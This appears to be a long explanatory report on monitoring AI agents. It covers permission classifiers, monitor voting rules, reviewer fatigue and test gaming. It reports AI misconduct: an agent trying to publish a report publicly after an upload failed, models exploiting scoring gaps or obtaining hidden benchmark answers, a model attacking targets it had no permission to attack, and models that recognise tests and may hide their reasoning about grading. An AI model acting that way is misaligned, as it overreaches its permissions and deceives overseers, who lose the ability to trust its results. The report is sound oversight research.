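The 17% miss rate on real actions represents nine misses out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it is presumably an average over several attempts. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone discovered it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. The rise from 1.8% to 5.7% is statistically much more certain, but it comes from synthetic examples of a single type of harm.

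In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. A third stage with the same model and the same information would probably repeat many of these mistakes. Anthropic suggests that a monitor reading the agent's reasoning would complement the classifier, since it could catch harmful intent behind an action that looks innocent.

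The 0.4% false alarm rate applies to single actions, and a long session contains many of them. If 100 harmless actions in a session went through these checks and the errors were independent, the classifier would wrongly block at least one of them in a third of such sessions. Anthropic therefore limited the disruption each false alarm causes. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. It has to stop and ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

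In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate, 81%, on tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous about what the user allowed. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use.

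In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent act unchecked, but arguably a step back for those who carefully check every action. In August, after auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in a test, Anthropic made it the default on several plans. By November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

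### Counting sources instead of votes

Monitors that read the same information are likely to make the same mistakes. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested a rule that accounts for this. An AI agent proposed a payment to a supplier, and twelve monitors checked the account and the amount. Each monitor was one of four small language models reading one of three sources: the invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website.

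When a payment needs approval, blocking a correct payment is a false alarm and approving a fraudulent one is a miss. The "all must approve" rule is equivalent to the any-alert rule, because a single refusal blocks the payment.

Zanolini measured which monitors failed together under attack. When monitors wrongly approved a fraud, nearly all of them had read the same source. The monitors that wrongly refused correct payments were spread across all three sources. Four monitors can therefore approve the same fraud, so a vote is safe only if it requires at least five approvals. But under some attacks, a correct payment gets fewer than five. Zanolini's rule instead approves a payment if the approving monitors have read at least two different sources. For example, one approval based on the invoice and one based on the supplier record are enough, but four based only on the invoice aren't.

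Zanolini chose the settings of the voting rules on half of the attacks and compared all the rules on the other half:

| A payment goes ahead if | Correct payments blocked | Frauds approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals come from at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| A weighted vote is high enough | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| At least five of 12 approve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| A majority approves | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| All 12 approve | 99.3% | 0.0% |

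The weighted vote, which gives more accurate monitors more weight, was the best vote-counting rule at this level of safety. It still blocked about eight times as many correct payments as the two-source rule (95% confidence interval for the difference, 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points). Most of the payments in the test were under attack, so these figures don't measure how often a rule would block payments on an ordinary day.

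Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the predictions and the criteria for success before collecting the data. The predicted advantage over vote counting was among those that held. Zanolini also predicted that after any attack aimed at blocking correct payments, the monitors that still approved reliably would cover at least two sources. This failed because one attack made ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments at least half the time, and the remaining two both read the same source, the invoice. Those two could also be the only monitors to approve a fraud, so no rule based only on the monitors' answers can handle both cases correctly. Zanolini reports this outcome as a negative result, as promised.

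Adding a thirteenth monitor, an ordinary program that compares the payment with the supplier record, solved the problem for all the attacks in the main test. With it, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments and the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%. Zanolini had also planned this comparison in advance, but as a secondary one.

A stricter version of the rule, which requires two approvals from outside any single source, was less successful. It approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments, although Zanolini had predicted an increase of at most two percentage points. The two-source rule's advantage was also smaller against attacks designed for a model whose attacks had not been used to choose the voting rules. In those four comparisons, the advantage ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 points, and in three of them it was below five points, Zanolini's threshold for practical importance.

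The experiment covers one invented payment task, and its three sources are independent by design. Two real records that draw on the same database would count as only one source. The twelve monitors are also much weaker than the best current models. In a smaller test that wasn't pre-registered, monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made so few mistakes that the two-source rule and several voting rules all had perfect results. With DeepSeek-V3.2, even the best rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments. Counting sources seems to help most when some monitors fail and others don't.

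Zanolini expects the idea to carry over to refunds, access rights and other actions that monitors can check against independent records. Whether an agent's run is harmful is less clear-cut, but the invented company could try something similar. Suppose three of its five monitors read the agent's record and two read the system logs, and only the first three share the 4,000 false alarms. A majority rule would still raise about 4,000 false alerts a week, because those three monitors are a majority. Requiring an alert from both sources would reduce that to about 70 and, if misses were independent, still catch 19 of the 20 incidents. But an incident that left no trace in the system logs would never reach a reviewer, even if all three monitors that read the agent's record flagged it.

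## Matching the number of alerts to reviewers' attention

An incident that a monitor flags still goes unnoticed if nobody opens the run. The company's 20 reviewers each work 40 hours a week and need ten minutes per alert, so together they can read 4,800 alerts a week. This is probably optimistic, since it leaves no time for meetings or alerts that take a whole afternoon to investigate.

### How many incidents reach a reader

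Suppose at first that reviewers recognise every incident they read. The single monitor raises 5,016 alerts a week, 16 of which are incidents. The reviewers read 96% of the alerts and see about 15 incidents. Five monitors with the any-alert rule raise about 24,770 alerts and flag nearly all 20 incidents. If the reviewers open these alerts in no particular order, they read only one in five and see about four incidents. Running five monitors instead of one would cost the company $80,000 more a week, and its reviewers would find about eleven fewer incidents.

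Sorting the queue by the number of monitors that flagged each run solves this problem if the monitors' errors are independent. Only about 268 runs a week get two or more alerts, and they include 19.9 of the 20 incidents.

| Monitors and queue | Alerts per week | Incidents flagged | Incidents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5,016 | 16 | 15.3 |
| Five, independent errors, unsorted | 24,770 | 20.0 | 3.9 |
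| Five, independent errors, most alerts first | 24,770 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Five, overlapping errors, unsorted | 9,007 | 17.0 | 9.1 |
| Five, overlapping errors, most alerts first | 9,007 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

The last two rows use the overlap from the earlier example, in which every monitor flags the same 4,000 harmless runs and misses the same three incidents. Sorting still works, but it leaves little spare reviewing capacity, because those 4,000 runs have five alerts each and go to the top of the queue. If four reviewers were ill, the others would read only 3,840 alerts that week and see 12 incidents instead of 17.

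Even the single monitor produces slightly more alerts than the reviewers can check, leaving 216 over every week. If the reviewers always took the oldest alert first, the backlog would reach about 11,000 within a year, and by then each new alert would wait more than two weeks. The company would do better to discard the alerts with the lowest suspicion scores each week than to let every incident wait.

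### Whether reviewers recognise what they read

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. As they worked with Claude Code, they reviewed the agent's actions one at a time in permission prompts. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

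Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the tester approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having a person check after the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people seem to have been especially likely to miss the commands that the classifier also missed.

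Testers also did worse later in a session, reportedly blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. A difference of 75 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but the gap may be smaller among developers protecting their own files.

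Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more attentively. Part of the difference must have another cause, since people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

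A system that asks for approval too often can lose its reviewers altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

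People whose main job is to judge alerts probably do much better. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested twelve employees of a security operations centre (SOC), which watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. The employees correctly judged 83% of the alarms they were shown from their own workplace, but could rarely give a correct reason. The 83% covers both true and false alarms, so it isn't a detection rate, and people may concentrate harder than usual when they know researchers are watching.

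Reviewers read 19.9 incidents a week from the company's sorted queue. The company finds about 16 of them if reviewers recognise 80%, but fewer than three if they do as badly as Anthropic's testers, and no improvement to the monitors could make up for that.

### A model of the tiring reviewer

In June 2026, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the day's reviews add up. The probability that the reviewer makes the right decision after ℓ reviews is

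r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%, after 40 more reviews, and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as dangerous or in need of approval. A program gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold to the reviewer. All others went ahead. Dangerous actions could therefore get through because the program didn't escalate them or because the tired reviewer approved them. The best threshold escalated well under 100% of actions:

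| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it on people, and says that the peak in safety follows from that assumption. His reviewer also starts perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The best shares to escalate are high partly because two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. Where nearly all actions are harmless, as at the company, escalating 64% would be far too much.

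In the model, reading an extra alert never makes the reviewer miss an earlier one, but a harmless alert leaves the reviewer slightly more tired when they reach an incident later in the queue. Escalating more alerts therefore backfires when the added alerts are much less likely to be real than those already in the queue.

At the company with *C* = 25 per day, each reviewer would have to read 248 alerts a day, at less than two minutes each, to get through all 24,770 from five monitors. Even if that speed did no harm in itself, average reliability would be about 34%, and the reviewers would recognise about seven incidents a week. If they read only the runs with at least two alerts, each would have fewer than three a day, and together they would recognise all 19.9 incidents.

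### Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security centres

Alarm fatigue, a well-known problem in hospitals, means that people respond less to alarms after hearing too many, most of them false or unimportant. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an irregular heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

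Even the true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate that no one on duty remembered hearing. Their study counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded to them. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but have not established how strong the relationship is.

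The company's reviewers get an alert every ten minutes, nearly as often as an intensive care bed sounds an alarm. But only 0.32% of the single monitor's alerts were real, compared with about 11% of the heart rhythm alarms.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to about 1.3 million reminders from an electronic record system, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine. A typical clinician accepted 19% of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

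The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't fall over time. Ancker and colleagues therefore found evidence that clinicians respond less when they get many uninformative alerts at once, but not that they tire of alerts in general. They cite an earlier study in which responses to a different kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They compared different clinicians, so those with many reminders may differ in other ways. Accepting a reminder also isn't always the right decision.

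Security analysts are probably the closest comparison for AI oversight, because they too read records of computer activity. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes the number in its title from one analyst's remark in interviews with 21 people at seven security centres. In a separate survey of 20 analysts, one estimated that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, while another estimated 50 in 200.

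The analysts said most of their false positives were "benign triggers", their term for alerts that are technically correct but have a legitimate explanation. One tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that knew they were running them. Another flagged a database attack every time a shop sold a drop-leaf table, because "drop table" is a command that deletes data. The staff couldn't switch that rule off because it might one day detect a real attack.

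Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Some of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that security firms forward too many alarms to customers because they fear blame for leaving one out. The extra alarms use up the customers' attention. The company could face the same problem if it rewards monitor builders for catching incidents without counting the reviewers' time their monitors take up.

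### Why people miss rare incidents

Reviewers can miss incidents simply because they are rare, even when the reviewers aren't tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

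One reason people miss rare targets is that they get used to answering "nothing here" and stop searching too early. Another is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing the rare ones.

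A reviewer at the company sees an incident about once every nine days with one monitor, but only about once every five weeks with five monitors and an unsorted queue. Only 0.08% of the alerts in that queue are real, far below the 1% in the baggage experiment. If errors are independent, about 7% of runs with two or more alerts contain real incidents. Sorting therefore also gives reviewers a part of the queue where incidents are common enough to expect.

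The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI oversight better than their size. AI reviewers also face rare incidents and repeated alerts with the same harmless explanation. But they study a run for ten minutes rather than glancing at a suitcase for a few seconds, and their unread alerts make no sound. The company will therefore have to measure its own recognition rate instead of using one from another field.

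### Why extra checks can make people less careful

Having a second person check each alert might catch more incidents, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against this kind of solution in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure in three ways.

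A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with aeroplane engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane. At a nuclear facility, the equivalent is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Similarly, a company that gives five monitors access to all its records has five systems that an attacker could break into.

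Sagan also described social shirking, where people take less care because they expect others to do the work. The third problem is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take greater risks. At the company, managers who trust their five monitors might give the agents access to more systems.

Shirking matters most for the review team. Suppose one reader recognises 80% of incidents. If two readers work independently and stay equally careful, together they will recognise 96%. But if each relies on the other and recognises only 55%, the pair will catch about 80%, the same as one careful reader, at twice the labour cost. A software monitor doesn't detect fewer incidents when other monitors are added, so this argument applies to the people who read the alerts, and perhaps to the people who build the monitors.

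Experiments suggest that such a large decline is possible. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of checking an automated system checked so little that pairs found no more failures than people working alone. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better. The company should therefore record each reader's decision separately and hide it from the other reader until both have finished.

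Sagan's critics accept that these problems exist but dispute how much they matter. Matthew Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* adds other ways extra guards could backfire, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and reports some evidence of these other effects at American nuclear plants after 2001. But Bunn argues that his points and Sagan's only show the need to think carefully about the number of guards, and that adding some could still bring a large benefit. Ghaffarzadegan built Sagan's three mechanisms into a simulation. Common-mode errors made security fall as the number of guards grew, and shirking made that fall worse and wasted effort, but overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. Because the simulation assumes these mechanisms, it can't show how strong they are in reality.

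### Ways to relieve the reviewers

Ranking and grouping are the most promising remedies for the company because they reduce the work without requiring reviewers to concentrate harder. If errors are independent, 20 reviewers could spend three hours on each of the 268 runs with at least two alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that medical systems that rank alerts by severity have shown promise, but only in single-site studies.

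Ranking is dangerous because nobody reads the bottom of the list. Suppose a new kind of incident appears 100 times a week and only one monitor can detect it. If reviewers never open runs with a single alert, they will miss all 100. If they use their remaining time to open about 4,500 of these runs at random, they will see about 18 of the incidents in the first week. The company could run the sorted queue with one or two reviewers, but it would give up this random sampling.

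Grouping puts alerts with the same apparent cause together so that a reviewer can handle them as a batch. This works well for benign triggers. If the 4,000 harmless runs that every monitor flags fall into 100 groups of 40, reviewers can open two runs from each group and finish in 33 hours instead of 667. But if one of the 40 runs in a group is an incident that looks like the others until it is opened, reviewers have a 5% chance of opening it. The company should use narrow groups for actions that could do serious damage, and should not group runs simply because the same monitor flagged them.

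Reviewing plans instead of single steps reduces the number of decisions per run, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people take those decisions more seriously. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning with it. Later they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite the same study for another shortcut, which is assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.

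An incident at Anthropic shows why this assumption is risky. Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the original plan. Plan review therefore works best together with a program that stops the agent when it departs from the approved plan. Even at two minutes per plan, the company's reviewers could cover only 2.4% of its million weekly runs, so they would have to choose the jobs that could do the most harm.

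Rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, moves people to other work before their attention fades. If Turan's curve were right and *C* were 25, the company could have 40 people review for half a day each instead of 20 people all day. Each would read 24 alerts a day instead of 48, and average reliability would rise from about 88% to 100%. But if Ancker and colleagues are right that many uninformative alerts matter more than total workload, rotation will help less. It also can't help much if fresh reviewers already miss most incidents, as Anthropic's testers did.

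Mitchell and colleagues also suggest deliberate friction, meaning steps that slow reviewers down and make them think. Laboratory evidence on this is discouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms.

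The company could create similar bursts by mixing planted incidents, like those it uses to test monitors, into the queue. Suppose 240 of the 4,800 alerts that reviewers read each week are planted. About one alert in 20 would then be an incident, planted or real, and the company could estimate the team's recognition rate to within about five percentage points every week. In the single monitor's unsorted queue, the planted incidents would displace real alerts, and the number of real incidents read would fall from 15.3 to 14.5. If reviewers recognise 80% of incidents without planted ones in the queue, they would have to recognise at least 84% with them to make up for the loss. In the sorted queue, the planted incidents would replace only runs at the bottom, which are almost never incidents.

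It is uncertain whether planting cases improves recognition. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect of rarity as particularly stubborn. Planted cases could do harm if reviewers assume that every striking alert is a test. They are still worth using to measure recognition, because without them the company does not know whether its reviewers recognise 80% of incidents or 14%.

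*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) combines several of these remedies in a design for submarine crews. The system would estimate how busy an operator is from data such as the boat's depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the operator was busy, it would handle low-risk alerts automatically and show only the most suspicious step of each of the others. It would keep a record of everything it hid and regularly send some of the routine cases to a person, so that the crew didn't get used to approving everything. Nobody has yet tested whether the estimates predict how well people review. The company can more easily find out when its reviewers are overloaded by checking whether they recognise fewer planted incidents on busy days.

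## Checking whether models game the tests

The company's figures so far rest on the assumption that its agents behave the same way whether or not anyone measures them, and gaming breaks this assumption. A model games a measurement when it scores well without having the quality being measured. This can happen in three ways. Training that rewards a score can teach the model to do whatever raises that score. An agent can cheat on a task, for instance by finding the answer instead of working it out. A model can also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in use. These can occur separately, so a model that never notices a test may still have learned to please its grader. Noticing a test also doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves.

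### When the score becomes the goal

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point in 1975 about statistics governments use to steer monetary policy.

A mild form of the problem can occur without training. Suppose the company tests ten equally safe versions of its agent and releases the one with the best score. That score will overstate the agent's safety by about 1.5 standard errors on average, because the versions' scores differ only by chance. Training repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times, and can produce ways of raising the score that nobody had thought of.

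Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In a simplified version of their model, a worker puts effort *m* into a measured task and effort *u* into an unmeasured one, and earns a bonus α for each unit of *m*. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

α*m* + *m* + *u* − ½(*m*² + *u*² + *mu*)

The second and third terms are the satisfaction of doing each task, so the worker does some of both without a bonus. The last term is the cost of effort. Because it contains *mu*, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The best choice is *m* = (2 + 4α)/3 and *u* = (2 − 2α)/3, so a larger bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. The table also shows what happens if the employer adds a second bonus of the same size:

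| Bonuses | Effort on task A | Effort on task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 for task A | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| A second bonus of 0.5 for task A | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the value of a job depends on whichever of its two tasks is done worse, a bonus for task A alone is worse than no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom use their full model to explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström advises rewarding performance across all tasks, not just those easiest to count.

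A model in training doesn't get tired, but a change that raises one score can damage another quality, which has the same effect as the *mu* term. Without this side effect, rewarding the measured quality does no harm. If the two qualities support each other, as tested and untested programming skills might, rewarding one improves both.

A new metric therefore closes the gap if it measures something that the existing rewards damage. For example, a model that refuses everything would pass Anthropic's refusal test but fail its test of innocent requests. A second refusal benchmark that ranks models almost identically to the first is like a second bonus for task A, because it increases the reward for refusing and does nothing for the requests that the model should answer. Adding metrics also can't protect a quality that nobody knows how to measure.

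### Training against a monitor

The same thing can happen to monitors if a developer trains on their alerts. Suppose the company sends every flagged incident to the developer of its agent as an example of what not to do. Its monitor flags 16 incidents a week and misses four. Suppose those four are of a kind it never recognises. If training removes 90% of the kind it does recognise, the agent will cause 5.6 incidents a week instead of 20. The monitor will flag 1.6 of them, so its detection rate will fall from 80% to 29%.

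This agent is much safer than before, though not by as much as the 90% drop in flagged incidents suggests. But training could teach the agent to do some of the same things in ways the monitor misses. If a third of the 14.4 incidents that disappeared from the alerts still happen undetected, the true total is 10.4 a week. The monitor flags 1.6 either way, so the company can't tell whether this has happened.

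OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored instead of only about the task. On a test of whether a model falsifies records under pressure, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of training for ability and the release of o3. The share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to mention the grading. It also warns that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then improve on those tests, which could keep selecting for models that misbehave only where developers aren't checking.

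Training on a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") is especially risky because many monitors rely on it. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally shown this reasoning to some of its training graders. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the evidence made OpenAI less worried about these incidents, but that OpenAI still expects that enough of this training pressure would make reasoning less useful for monitoring. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic had made the same mistake with three models, in 8% of their training episodes. Two leading developers have accidentally broken their own rule, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a supplier's model has never been trained on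 its reasoning.

### Cheating on tasks

How a tester scores cheating can determine the result of an evaluation. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and got three very different estimates:

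| How METR treated detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Even the lowest estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR found, because an undetected cheat counts as a success.

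Counting cheats as failures can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and obtained its hidden answers. Anthropic later reported in a correction that a better detection method had found 11 more unintended solutions in a multi-agent set-up. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran these problems, the model still got eight of them right. In a single-agent set-up, the correction added three more cases and lowered the score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. Cheating therefore changed the BrowseComp result very little, though it made the time horizon almost unusable. An overseer can't know how much cheating has affected a result without searching the records for it.

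Results vary just as much between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with very hard hacking problems and a decoy that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

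But Astra did overstep in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in the same card. In simulated hacking exercises where the internet appeared to be open, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate of cheating therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so the company should test its agents with its own instructions.

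### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can increase even when nobody trains for it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of alignment-test samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of its training. This stage came before any safety training and rewarded the model only for solving tasks, none of which came from alignment tests.

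OpenAI's post on metagaming helps to explain the rise. The model never stated that it was in an alignment test when it was taking tests of ability, so it wasn't simply mistaking every test for an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise either, because metagaming also increased on tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its release. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased markedly over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block release. The model seems to have reasoned about tests mainly when doing so was useful.

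Newer models have higher rates. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage, and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. OpenAI also had Astra redo, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 real tasks from its coding agent, Codex. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the rates for Anthropic's models from automated audits, in which one program examines the model's internal activity and another judges the findings.

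| Model | Setting | Share with evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's environments | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, same effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex tasks | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audits | 35% |
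| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | 43% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures aren't comparable, because the rates for GPT models count what the model wrote in its reasoning, while Anthropic's audits also detect awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. Within each setting, though, the newest model has the highest rate. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the company's largest models, also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

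A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so checking its written reasoning can miss a lot of awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They built a probe, a simple formula that uses this activity to distinguish test questions from real users' messages. Given a random test question and a random user message, the best version of the probe for each model correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of the answers to test questions contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the probe's readings barely predicted which answers did (the correlation was always below 0.19). The test questions also differed from the users' messages in subject and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences.

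### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A natural objection is that recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it would anyway. Someone who notices a speed camera may have been driving within the limit all along. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Only the last of these makes a test misleading, and the size of the error is roughly

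(share of aware runs in the test − share in use) × change in behaviour when aware

If awareness of being tested has no effect on a model's behaviour, even a 50% rate of awareness does no damage. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% figure is supposed to count only transcripts in which awareness shaped a real choice, but it doesn't show whether the model chose better or worse as a result.

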